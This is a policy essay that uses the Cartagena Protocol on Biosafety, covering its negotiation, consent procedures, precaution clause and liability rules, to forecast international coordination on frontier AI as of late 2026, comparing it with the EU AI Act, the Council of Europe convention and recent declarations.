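# What the international biosafety regime predicts for global coordination on AI risk

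## The biosafety regime and how it can inform forecasts about AI

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is a treaty about international trade in genetically modified living organisms, such as seeds, trees and fish. Governments adopted it in January 2000, and it came into force in 2003. By 2024 it had 173 parties, which are those that have ratified or acceded to the treaty, not just signed it. Its best-known rule lets a country refuse an import when the science is uncertain. The wider biosafety regime also includes national laws, trade agreements, food standards and aid programmes.

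The biosafety regime is worth studying to forecast how governments will handle artificial intelligence. Most of the world's governments accepted binding rules on a new and profitable technology while they still disagreed about whether it was dangerous. They now disagree in a comparable way about frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. For biosafety, we can also study what happened in the quarter-century after governments accepted the rules.

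### Modified crops and the road to the Protocol

A modified crop is a plant whose DNA engineers have changed directly in the laboratory, often by inserting a gene from an unrelated species. Ordinary breeding also changes a plant's genes, but breeders can cross only plants that can reproduce together. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. *Biosafety* (Tsioumani, 2021) traces its use in farming. The first modified food to reach American shops, in 1994, was the Flavr Savr tomato, which had a longer shelf life but failed commercially. Two later products, Bt cotton and Roundup Ready soybeans, started the worldwide argument. Bt cotton makes its own insecticide. Roundup Ready soybeans survive the weedkiller glyphosate, so a farmer can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. The Protocol's term, "living modified organism",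 also covers animals and microbes, but not dead products such as oil pressed from modified maize.

Governments disagreed about these crops partly because they stood to gain and lose different things. Supporters expected higher yields and less spraying. Sceptics feared that inserted genes would pass to wild relatives, that the insecticide would kill harmless insects, and that new proteins would cause allergies, and nobody could recall a plant once it had spread. Tsioumani adds the economic grievance that companies had designed their crops for the farms and markets of rich countries, so a poorer country might take on the ecological risk for little benefit and come to depend on a handful of seed firms. The big exporters worried that importers would cite safety to protect their own farmers from competition.

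In Europe, the dispute over modified crops coincided with a food scandal. *Regulating Genetic Engineering*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that for a decade after scientists identified mad cow disease in 1986, the British government and the cattle industry likened it to scrapie, a sheep disease then assumed to be harmless to humans. Infectious material stayed in the food supply, and people contracted a fatal brain disorder from it. British ministers admitted the link in 1996, the year modified crops began arriving in Europe. After that, Europeans had little trust in official assurances about a new kind of food.

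The treaty's legal basis is the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. Developing countries, which hold much of the world's biodiversity, insisted that the Convention deal with biotechnology as well as conservation. The Convention required parties to control the risks of living modified organisms and to consider a separate protocol on them. A working group began drafting the protocol in the mid-1990s. In February 1999, talks in Cartagena, Colombia, broke down over trade, and delegates finished the protocol in Montreal eleven months later.

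### Weak and strong precaution

In its weak form, precaution is the rule that a government may act against a possible harm without scientific certainty about it. The standard example is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted alongside the Convention in 1992. Under Principle 15, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" where serious or irreversible damage threatens. The principle does not settle who must prove what, and a government can follow it and still approve a product.

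The strong form reverses the burden of proof, so a developer may not proceed until it has shown that its product is safe. Pure cases are rare. The closest in the history of genetic engineering is a pause that biologists adopted in 1974, when a committee of scientists asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments until they understood the hazards better. Biologists adopted this pause without anyone having to show that the experiments caused harm.

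Even a weak rule can have a large effect in practice. Under the Protocol, an importing government's failure to answer an application does not count as consent, so a product can stay out of a country for years even though no official has judged it unsafe.

Critics mostly object to the strong form. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) argued that a product's absolute risk is hard to establish, and that regulators should instead compare a new product with the one it would replace. This is sensible advice, but such comparisons can mislead, as they did when British officials compared mad cow disease, then new, with a familiar disease.

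In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) quote a harsher verdict from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who says that precaution threatens to forbid "regulation, inaction, and every step in between", since each has uncertain dangers of its own. They still defend the precautionary principle, and argue that it already obliges states to regulate AI. Treaties on climate, fisheries, chemicals and biotechnology, including the Protocol, contain some version of it, and it has spread into public health, so it is no longer a purely environmental rule. Many AI researchers think that advanced AI could cause human extinction, which is as serious and irreversible as damage can be. The authors therefore argue that disagreement about the odds does not justify doing nothing, and that the human right to life gives states a positive duty to act.

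Inferring a duty of precaution from the Protocol is doubtful, because it allows a party to refuse an import under uncertainty but does not require it to. The Protocol is better evidence for precaution as a justification than as an obligation, a distinction that Druzin and colleagues also draw. They acknowledge that in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found no authoritative court decision recognising the precautionary principle as general or customary international law. A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has since tied precaution to states' duty of due diligence, which helps their case. But even if the duty were settled, a forecaster could infer little from it about whether states would comply.

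### Forecasting from one regime

To forecast AI coordination from the biosafety regime, we need to identify how the regime produced a result, what conditions that depended on, and whether AI in 2026 meets them. A resemblance between crops and AI is not enough. For example, countries could keep out modified maize because seed travels as cargo, which customs officers can stop. An open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters so that anyone can copy and run it, crosses borders as a download, so the maize precedent gives no reason to expect that countries will keep such models out. The precedent still applies to the specialised chips that train frontier models, because they travel as cargo.

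Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, supports this approach. Hatz reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and found that much of their value did not depend on close similarity between the two. Critics often dismiss such comparisons because the technologies differ so much, but we can still learn from finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why.

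A single regime is limited evidence for forecasts about AI, however. Europe turned against modified crops during an unrelated food scandal in the 1990s, and we can't know what would have happened without it. Treaty membership also doesn't determine whether a country grows modified crops. In *Risk-appropriate, science-based innovation regulations are important*, Ludlow, Falck-Zepeda and Smyth count 19 parties that had adopted them by 2019. They think regulation probably kept the crops out of 30 others, and they set aside another 121 non-adopting parties, where the reasons included a lack of money, research or capable agencies. The stakes differ as well. Governments compete for military advantage in AI, so a state that fears falling behind has a military reason to refuse restraint. Grain exporters had no such reason.

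The choice of analogy also matters. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* surveys 55 analogies for AI and warns that each suggests its own approach to regulation, and that a poor one can do lasting damage once lawmakers have relied on it. Modified organisms have served as an analogy before, in early debates about nanotechnology.

*Genetically Modified Organisms*, an essay for AI Pulse subtitled "A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance", begins by describing a technology before naming it. Mostly American companies have invested in it, most scientists and policy elites consider its products safe, and some commentators warn of planet-wide catastrophe. The description fits both GMOs and AI, and the obvious lesson is that expert approval does not secure public acceptance. It fits AI less well in one respect, because some of the most prominent people warning about AI also build it, whereas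 seed companies did not warn that their own seeds would cause disaster.

Protesters in Europe stopped genetically modified crops for some years, even though powerful companies wanted to sell them. The protests were mostly small, but the campaigners had Green politicians in several governments, supermarkets feared losing customers, and national governments could ban crops that the European Union had approved. Shoppers also gave up little, because the first modified foods offered them no obvious benefit. Campaigners for a pause in AI can likewise draw on public worry, but a great many people already find AI useful. If companies stopped training new models, these people would give up less than it may seem, because they could keep using the existing ones.

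### Asilomar and what the treaty adds

People who compare AI with genetic engineering most often cite the Asilomar conference, held in California in February 1975, rather than the treaty. About 140 people met there to decide whether to lift the voluntary 1974 pause in research. Paul Berg, the biochemist who led the call for the pause, later wrote that all academic and industrial laboratories had observed it. Most of the attendees were scientists, including five from the Soviet Union, but lawyers, journalists and officials also came. They agreed that the work should resume under safeguards matched to the risk of each kind of experiment. The US National Institutes of Health issued official guidelines in July 1976.

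*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, bases its genetic engineering case on this episode and on later disputes over editing human embryos. The case does not draw on the Protocol. Vermeer argues that the 1974 pause succeeded because the researchers were a fairly small community, broadly agreed that the risks were real, and kept to technical safety questions on which evidence could help them reach a shared view. Embryo editing involved more interested parties and raised ethical questions that no experiment could answer. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies from edited embryos. The work breached national regulations, and other researchers who knew of it had not stopped it.

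Vermeer concludes that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without consensus on the risks. One attempt had already failed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, but even many of its signatories ignored it.

Vermeer allows that a frightening incident might change the prospects for coordination. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that opinion is already shifting. In its model, a moratorium serves a state's own interest once the expected harm from losing control of AI is high enough, and it cites expert statements, government action and opinion polls as signs that leaders and voters think this expected harm is rising. This is a real change since Vermeer wrote, but it still falls well short of the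 agreement among biologists in 1975, who could see one another's laboratories and did not widely suspect one another of preparing to race ahead.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) draws a more optimistic lesson from the conference, that controls need not hold back science, because decades of research followed without a documented public health incident. That record rests on Berg's own recollection, published in 2008. The safeguards may have worked, or the experiments may never have been very dangerous. Ludlow and colleagues point out that most new research no longer takes place in fully contained facilities, because evidence of safety has grown, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly true. To that extent, the record offers no reassurance about a technology that does turn out to be dangerous.

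AI also differs from genetic engineering in what regulators can physically control. Genetic engineers worked with cell cultures, which an inspector could find and a laboratory could lock up. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) still cites Asilomar as a precedent for self-regulation, but it adds that algorithms and data are easy to copy, and so identifies computing power as what regulators can best control.

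At Asilomar in 1975, scientists set rules for their own laboratory research. The treaties began with products that leave the laboratory, where the conditions of 1975 soon stopped holding. The conference had set moral objections aside. Its guidelines had force mainly because researchers needed government grants, and, as Ludlow and colleagues note, people recognised even then that the guidelines did not cover private companies. That gap matters a good deal for AI, where private companies lead development.

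People raised the excluded questions again once there were modified seeds to sell. The Protocol lets a government weigh some social and economic effects of an import, such as harm to small farmers, as well as its safety. Some parties also used aid to spread their own style of regulation. They paid for other countries' national biosafety frameworks, which are the laws, agencies and procedures through which a country decides on modified organisms. Ludlow and colleagues deplore all this and call the Protocol one of the biggest barriers to innovation in the field, so their account of its harms is best read as the case against it. The absences are undisputed: the Protocol came into force without the United States, Argentina or Canada, which are the first, third and fourth largest producers of modified crops and have never become parties. By contrast, both academic and industrial laboratories observed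 the scientists' pause, and the Soviet delegates at Asilomar joined the agreement on how to resume the work.

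## What the Cartagena Protocol requires and how it was agreed

Governments negotiated the Protocol between July 1996 and January 2000. The mandate they had agreed in Jakarta in November 1995 focused the treaty on modified organisms that cross borders, so it would deal mainly with trade and only lightly with organisms that a country developed and grew for itself.

A working group chaired by Veit Koester of Denmark met six times. The Convention on Biological Diversity's official record, *Report of the Extraordinary Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2000), says the group spent half of those meetings assembling a text to negotiate from, because every substantive provision came from governments' own submissions. When the sixth meeting opened in Cartagena in February 1999, the draft still had more than 670 square brackets, which mark wording that somebody rejects. The law review article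 *The Biosafety Protocol* (2000) concludes that negotiators had settled no basic issue before they arrived. Environment officials had dominated the early rounds, and governments had not finished consulting their own trade, farming and science agencies.

### The coalitions and the breakdown in Cartagena

By then most governments had joined coalitions that reflected their trade as much as their wealth. The Miami Group, which first met in Miami in the summer of 1998, consisted of Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay. Its members exported, or expected to export, genetically modified soya, maize and canola. They wanted to exempt grain from any consent procedure and keep their rights under trade agreements. The United States had not joined the parent Convention, so it could speak but not vote, and Canada usually spoke for the group.

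The Like-Minded Group contained most developing countries. It was in effect the Group of 77 and China, their usual bloc at the United Nations, without Argentina, Chile and Uruguay. Third World Network, a campaigning organisation based in Malaysia that followed the talks, thought the departure of those three ended a near-paralysis among developing countries and united them. The group wanted the requirement for an importing country's consent to cover every living modified organism, and wanted rules on liability and on harm to livelihoods.

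The European Union wanted an operative clause on precaution and shipping papers that identified modified grain. Switzerland, Norway, Japan, Mexico and South Korea formed the Compromise Group during the last hours in Cartagena. Japan was the largest importer of modified organisms, so the group had a large stake in the outcome. The countries of Central and Eastern Europe negotiated as a fifth bloc and mostly sided with the EU.

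Juan Mayr, Colombia's environment minister, chaired the final session. The draft excluded grain from the consent procedure, as the exporters wished. The EU offered to accept the draft with some changes, provided that the treaty's members would decide at their first meeting how the procedure should apply to grain. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Sixth Meeting of the Open-ended Ad Hoc Working Group on Biosafety* (1999) records that every coalition except the Miami Group backed a version of this offer. *Global GMO talks fail* (1999), a report by the farming news service FWi, says the Miami Group refused it, arguing that it would harm free trade. The exporters also wanted to delete the precaution clause from the decision procedure and, according to Third World Network, to subordinate the Protocol to World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements.

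The Like-Minded Group had offered to drop several demands, including liability rules and coverage of processed products, if importers could require consent for grain. When that offer failed, the group renewed all of them. Delegates suspended the meeting at five in the morning on 24 February. Tsioumani reports that Mayr later said every group except the Miami Group had made concessions. That is a little unfair to the exporters, who were defending a draft that already had much of what they wanted, but it explains why most delegations blamed them.

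### The bargain in Montreal

Mayr spent the rest of 1999 in informal talks with the coalitions. In Vienna that September, he seated two spokespeople from each at a round table and used coloured balls, and later stuffed animals, to draw lots for who spoke first. The talks produced no breakthrough, but the coalitions agreed on some basic concepts for grain and for the treaty's relationship to trade law.

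In late 1999 the WTO's ministerial conference in Seattle collapsed amid protests, and a proposal to set up a WTO working group on biotechnology failed with it. Tsioumani counts Seattle and growing public pressure among the reasons why the next session of the biosafety talks succeeded. The exporters had lost a forum that might have suited them better, though it is hard to separate the effect of that loss from the progress Mayr had already made. Even then, few people expected success. IISD's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, a briefing from a Canadian research institute, reports that environmentalists were astonished when the negotiators left Montreal with a treaty.

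Delegates from 133 governments met there from 24 January 2000. The exporters gave way on precaution, which stayed in the articles on import decisions. In return, grain got a separate, lighter procedure that did not require consent under the treaty. Delegates moved the trade question from the articles to the preamble. They also postponed disputes over liability, compliance and the exact labelling of grain, leaving the treaty's members to work out the rules later.

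The last dispute was over what the documents shipped with a cargo of grain must state. Just before midnight on 28 January, Mayr suspended the closing session so that the coalitions could settle it. They agreed on the words "may contain" living modified organisms, and delegates adopted the Protocol shortly before five in the morning. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 January 2000* (2000) notes that some delegates had expected precaution or trade law to be the final obstacle. It argues convincingly that each side could later interpret the compromise wording on those issues in its own way, whereas the cost of separating and documenting grain was immediate and certain. If AI negotiations follow this pattern, governments will agree to broad principles well before they agree to duties with an obvious cost, such as compulsory outside testing.

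Nearly everyone then claimed success. The European Commission (2000) told EU governments that it had achieved all its main objectives. The American delegate called the Protocol a great improvement on the version the talks had started with, and the Canadian delegate supported it but mentioned the limits of his mandate. Third World Network was less happy and described a final compromise that delegates "had been forced into".

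Exporters had reason to join the consensus because the countries demanding the treaty were their customers. Most of these countries had no modified crops to sell, but they could close their markets with or without a protocol. An agreed procedure at least promised some predictability, which the European delegate named as a benefit for the biotechnology industry. Countries without AI developers have similar bargaining power only to the extent that they can, in practice, deny a company access to their market.

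### Advance informed agreement: a shipment of seed

Advance informed agreement requires that an importing country receive notice and give its consent before the first shipment of a modified organism meant for release into its environment. The treaty text, in the annex to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Adoption of the Cartagena Protocol and interim arrangements* (2000), sets out the procedure mainly in Articles 7 to 10. Suppose a company wants to export seed for a maize that makes its own insecticide. Nobody has shipped this maize to the importing country before, and both countries are parties to the Protocol.

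On 1 March the importing country's biosafety authority receives a written notification from the exporting country or, if that country requires it, from the company. Annex I lists fifteen kinds of information that the notification must contain, including the inserted DNA and the technique used, the regions where maize originated and is most diverse, and an existing risk assessment. It must also state whether the exporting country has itself banned the maize, and why. The exporting country's law must require the information to be accurate.

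**Acknowledgement.** The authority has ninety days to reply in writing, in this case until 30 May. In its reply, it confirms the date of receipt, says whether the file looks complete, and states whether it will handle the application under national law, which must be consistent with the Protocol, or under the Protocol's decision procedure. If it chooses the Protocol's procedure, it must also tell the company by the same deadline whether to wait for written consent or whether it may ship the seed after at least ninety days without that consent. A government can therefore choose to let its later silence count as permission, but an exporter cannot assume that it has done so.

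**Risk assessment.** The importing country must have the risk assessed before it decides. It may require the exporter to do the assessment and the notifier to pay for it. Under Annex III, assessors would first identify what is new about this maize, chiefly the insecticide in its tissues. They would then estimate how likely the maize is to cause harm where farmers will grow it, for example by killing harmless moths or crossing with local maize, and how serious that harm would be. They would combine these estimates into an overall risk and recommend whether it is acceptable or manageable. If they remain unsure, they can ask for more information or propose safeguards and monitoring.

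Under Annex III, assessors should compare these risks with those of the unmodified plant in the same environment. This resembles the comparative method that CNAS recommends. Assessments must also be "scientifically sound" and done case by case, so each modified maize needs its own assessment. Assessors should not necessarily treat a gap in knowledge as evidence of either danger or safety.

**Decision.** The authority must announce its decision within 270 days of receiving the notification, in this example by 26 November. It may approve the import, with or without conditions, or prohibit it. It may also request more information, and the days spent waiting for an answer do not count. If it asks for data on local moths and the company needs 200 days to collect them, the deadline moves to mid-June of the following year. The authority can also extend the deadline by a "defined period", and the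 treaty limits neither the length nor the number of extensions. It must give reasons for any of these decisions except an unconditional approval.

If the importing country has not answered by the end of June, it has failed to do what the treaty requires. The company still cannot ship the seed, because under Article 10.5 a missed deadline does not imply consent.

Under this rule, a hesitant government can leave an application unanswered without explaining anything, whereas to refuse the maize it would have to publish reasons that scientists and trading partners could attack. This makes it easy to fall into regulatory paralysis, where approval procedures exist but applications go undecided, or approved products stay blocked, for years. There was still a good argument for the rule. If silence meant consent, a company could get its product into a poor country merely because an office with a few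 staff had not read the file in time.

Under Article 12, the importing country may reverse an approval at any time in light of new scientific information. An exporter may ask for a review of a decision if it has new evidence or circumstances have changed, and the importing country must give a reasoned answer within ninety days. The country may still uphold its decision, and the Protocol creates no body to which a company can appeal.

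### Article 11: the same maize as animal feed

If a ship carries the same maize to a feed mill in the same country, advance informed agreement does not apply, even though the kernels are alive and would grow if planted. Article 7 excludes organisms intended for direct use as food or feed, or for processing, and Article 11 governs them instead.

Article 11 applies long before the maize is shipped. Once the exporting country approves the maize for its own market, it has fifteen days to post the decision on the Biosafety Clearing-House, the Protocol's shared database of national laws, risk assessments and decisions. The posting must describe the modification and include a risk assessment, and other parties may ask for more information. Article 11 does not require the exporter to notify the importing country of the first cargo, and it has no equivalent of the ninety-day acknowledgement found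 elsewhere in the treaty.

The importing country can still stop the maize, but only under its own law, which must be consistent with the Protocol's objective. A developing country without such a law may declare through the Clearing-House that it will decide on first imports after a risk assessment, within 270 days. If it has neither passed a law nor made a declaration, Article 11 does not stop the shipment. The effect of silence also differs, because a failure to decide by a country that has made the declaration implies neither consent nor refusal. Earth Negotiations Bulletin attributes the softer wording to delegates who pointed out that some national laws allowed implied consent.

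The seed procedure therefore protects countries even if they have done nothing, while the grain procedure mainly protects those that have already passed laws. This made the treaty's promise of capacity-building (money, training and equipment to implement it) more important to poorer importers.

The cargo's papers must state that it "may contain" living modified organisms, that nobody intends to release them into the environment, and whom to contact for information. They need not identify the variety. The seed shipment's papers must name the organism and its relevant traits and declare that the shipment complies with the Protocol. Some delegates in Montreal argued that nobody could know exactly how much modified grain a bulk shipment held, or where all of it would end up. The parties promised to settle the detailed requirements within two years of the treaty's entry into force in September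 2003. They failed to agree at their second meeting and left the matter to the third, in March 2006.

The division between seed and feed is biologically weak, since a farmer can plant either. Governments soon noticed this. Tsioumani recounts that during the southern African food shortage of 2002, Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe were willing to accept American maize that might be modified if it was milled first. Milled maize is no longer a living organism, so this would reduce the chance that people planted it. The division makes more political sense, because grain made up most of the exporters' trade in modified organisms, and they would probably not have accepted a treaty that required each importing country's consent for every new variety.

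Advance informed agreement also does not apply to organisms that only pass through a country or that go to a laboratory or other contained facility under the importing country's standards. The Protocol does not cover trade in medicines for humans if another international agreement or organisation deals with them. A country may still regulate transit and assess the risks of these medicines and of organisms for contained use. The parties can jointly exempt organisms that they consider unlikely to do harm, and a single country can waive the procedure for its own imports. Trade with non-parties need only be consistent with the Protocol's objective.

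### Precaution, livelihoods and trade law

The precaution clause for seed is Article 10.6, and Article 11.8 repeats it for grain. It applies when scientific information is too limited to be certain how much harm an organism might do to biodiversity in the importing country, taking human health into account. The uncertainty "shall not prevent that Party from taking a decision, as appropriate", to avoid or minimise the possible harm. The government could therefore refuse the maize seed because nobody had studied its effect on local moths, without having to show that the moths would die.

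The Miami Group had argued that the clause was unnecessary, since the preamble and Article 1 already referred to Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. It also objected, correctly, that the clause expressed precaution differently from Principle 15. Articles 10.6 and 11.8 leave out Principle 15's conditions that the damage be serious or irreversible and the measures cost-effective, so as written they also cover modest harms and expensive precautions. A government could apply those limits only by interpreting the two articles in light of Article 1.

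A draft of the clause had a second part on reviewing an importer's action once more scientific information became available, but the coalitions agreed to drop it. A refusal based on uncertainty therefore has no expiry date, and the exporter has to ask for a review. Governments must still assess risk, because Article 10.1 requires decisions on seed to follow the rules on risk assessment. The precautionary clause applies when an assessment leaves questions open.

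Article 26 allows a party deciding on imports to take account of socio-economic considerations "arising from the impact of living modified organisms" on biodiversity, especially its value to indigenous and local communities. Under this wording, a socio-economic harm counts only if it results from an effect on biodiversity. If a modified maize crossed with a traditional variety and farmers lost a crop they depended on, their loss would count. If they merely earned less because imported grain was cheaper, that probably would not. Tsioumani describes a wider range of possible concerns, including harm to local cultures and the replacement of traditional crops. The Like-Minded Group had wanted still more, such as an early warning system for commodities about to lose their market. Article 26 also requires decisions to be consistent with a country's international obligations, which Tsioumani takes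 to mean mainly those under trade agreements.

A precautionary refusal can conflict with those agreements. An article in the Cartagena draft dealt with such conflicts, but most delegates in Montreal rejected it because they thought it placed trade agreements above the Protocol. Negotiators replaced it with three statements in the preamble, adapting language from the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals. The first is that trade and environmental agreements should support each other. The second is that the Protocol does not imply "a change in the rights and obligations of a Party" under existing agreements. The third clarifies that the second is "not intended to subordinate this Protocol to other international agreements".

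An exporter can rely on the second statement and an importer on the third. Negotiators needed this ambiguity to reach agreement, and it left trade tribunals and governments to deal with the conflict case by case. Article 2.4 does not resolve the conflict either, because it allows a party to protect biodiversity more strictly than the Protocol requires only in accordance with the party's other obligations under international law.

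### The Clearing-House, compliance and liability

The treaty relies heavily on information that governments supply about themselves. Besides approvals of grain, each party must give the Clearing-House its biosafety laws, summaries of its risk assessments and its final decisions on imports and releases. Companies can ask an importing country to keep commercial secrets confidential, but not the general description of the organism or the summary of its risk assessment. This information helps governments with few scientists of their own, because they can read how others judged the same organism. The benefit depends on governments posting their decisions on time.

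Compliance was one of the subjects that delegates postponed. Article 34 required the parties to approve "cooperative procedures and institutional mechanisms" at their first meeting, including advice or assistance. The Protocol contains no fines or trade sanctions for a government that ignores its deadlines. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* lists the twenty-first meeting of the treaty's Compliance Committee for June 2026. Parties must report regularly on how they carry out the treaty. The strongest remedy in the text allows a country that receives an illegal shipment to ask the country of origin to take back or destroy the organisms at the country of origin's expense.

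Rules on liability took longer to agree. Article 27 instructed the parties to start work on rules for damage from cross-border movements of modified organisms, and to try to finish within four years of their first meeting in 2004. They finished in 2010, with the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol on Liability and Redress. It mainly requires countries to provide for a response when a modified organism damages biodiversity. As Tsioumani explains, it relies on national legislation for most of the rest, so it is hard to predict which cases of damage the rules will cover. Countries join it separately from the main treaty, and Malta did so only in June 2025.

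Governments kept their promise to return to liability, which had been too difficult to settle in 2000, but they did so late and left most of the substance to national law. This is a reason to expect less from an AI treaty that postpones its hardest provisions, but not to assume that those provisions will never be agreed.

### Arbitrary bans or a right to choose

Supporters and critics of the Protocol disagree about who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes two camps in Montreal. One held that scientists can inform the decision but politicians must make it, because they answer to the public. The other wanted decisions to rest on science and a competent regulator, because it feared that politicians would serve economic and national interests in the name of safety.

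*Safety, risk and the precautionary principle*, an essay from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, makes the critics' case. It compares precaution under the Protocol with American insecticide regulation. American regulators find the highest dose that has no visible effect on laboratory animals, then divide it by a hundred or a thousand to allow for differences between animals and people, and among people. The margin is very cautious, but regulators must let a company that meets the requirements sell its product. The essay argues that when precaution sets no requirements that guarantee approval, approval becomes guesswork, so only the largest firms can afford to apply, and public institutes that develop crops for poor farmers drop out.

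The treaty text largely supports the complaint that there is no finishing line. Neither Article 10.6 nor Annex III states how much evidence is enough, and no amount obliges a government to approve. The essay even understates its case, because it says the Protocol requires measures to be cost-effective, and those words do not appear in it. But "arbitrary" overstates what the treaty permits, since a party that refuses seed must have a scientifically sound assessment and give its reasons. The rule on silence leaves more room for arbitrary treatment, and critics of the precaution clause tend to overlook it.

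Applegate (2001), in *The Prometheus Principle*, traces the dispute to two views of genetic modification. In the first, which he associates with the United States, the technology brings large benefits and manageable risks, so regulators should judge each product separately. In the second, which he associates with the European Union, people are tampering with the workings of life, so every product of the technique deserves suspicion. The Protocol combines the two approaches. It covers organisms made with modern biotechnology, but assessors must then examine each one on its own merits. Applegate thinks that precaution, properly understood as a process for acting while the dangers are still uncertain, is the only principle that could reconcile the two systems. The Protocol supplies such a process, but two governments can follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions on the same maize from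 the same evidence, so it harmonises procedures much more than results.

Many environmental groups and importing countries regarded that freedom as the purpose of the treaty. The campaigners in Montreal welcomed it as the first treaty to treat living modified organisms as a distinct category. IATP (2000), an American farm-policy group, reported that fifteen civil society organisations from the six exporting countries of the Miami Group had publicly opposed their own governments' position. The campaigners were disappointed by the rules on grain, because a country needed a law of its own to exercise the right to choose.

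In the closing session, Uganda's delegate said his country saw a role for biotechnology in farming and medicine but supported precaution, notably because its human and institutional capacity in the field was still low. A poor country in that position has good reason to want the right to refuse what it cannot yet assess, but it will also find it hard to produce the assessment it needs to approve anything.

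## International AI rules in 2026 compared with the Protocol

By December 2026 governments had two binding sets of AI rules, a convention on AI and human rights and a European Union law with fines. They also had a scientific panel and an annual forum at the United Nations, and several recent nonbinding declarations. No treaty gave a country advance notice of a new frontier model or a right to withhold consent.

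### What exists and whom it binds

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium. These duties apply fully to public authorities, but each state may choose other measures for private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet in use.

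The EU's AI Act directly binds any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Under Articles 51 to 55, a developer whose model takes more than 10^25 computing operations to train must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Unless it can show that the model poses no systemic risk, it must test the model, reduce the dangers it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, The Next Web, August 2026). The EU has delayed and revised other parts of the Act.

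The UN bodies have no such powers. The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) created a 40-member scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel writes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the Dialogue meets for up to two days a year. Both cover only non-military AI and depend on existing UN resources and voluntary donations. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but the United States has since said, according to the Inquirer, that it will not cede authority over AI to international bodies.

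The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion of AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, a UN information page from UNRIC, reports that the panel had already warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm". In 2027 the chairs of the second Dialogue must consult governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas". The biosafety talks were further along in 1995, when governments already had a mandate for a treaty.

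Three declarations followed in the autumn of 2026. In September, Norway and Finland launched an appeal with eighteen other states and the European Commission. The appeal, set out in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. By 20 November, 32 states had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

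Companies as well as governments signed the Paris Call of 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The list stayed open, and two weeks later French President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government. Signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Developers promise to be able to shut down models under their control and to support outside evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that the text sets no shared risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Canada's published version names transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent priorities, while the French text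 in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds verification.

On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants governments to develop it within a year and back it with independent oversight. Three days earlier, his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation", but something countries could use to build their own safety institutions. A year may be enough for that, although the Protocol took three and a half years to negotiate even with a mandate, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

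China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists alongside the UN initiatives. Governments could therefore end up with competing forums, whereas the biosafety negotiators worked under a single parent convention.

### The Protocol's parts and their counterparts

| Part of the Protocol | Nearest AI counterpart, December 2026 | What is missing |
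|---|---|---|
| Notice and consent before first import | Notice to the European Commission of large models | Any duty to wait for consent |
| Risk assessment | Testing duties in the AI Act; evaluation framework promised in Paris | A common method, and binding force outside the EU |
| Shared database | Public repository promised in Paris | A duty to post decisions |
| Capacity-building | UN fund proposed by Guterres | An agreed fund |
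| Liability | Paris promise to clarify responsibility | Rules on who pays for cross-border damage |
| Compliance | EU fines; reports by parties to the Council of Europe convention | A worldwide body that reviews compliance |

The AI Act's closest match to advance informed agreement is its requirement that developers notify the Commission. A modified crop stays out while its application goes unanswered, whereas a developer that has met its duties under the AI Act may sell its model unless the Commission intervenes. If the AI regulator is understaffed, products therefore reach the market by default. This difference is a reason to doubt that the AI Act will keep models off the market for years, as happened with some modified crops.

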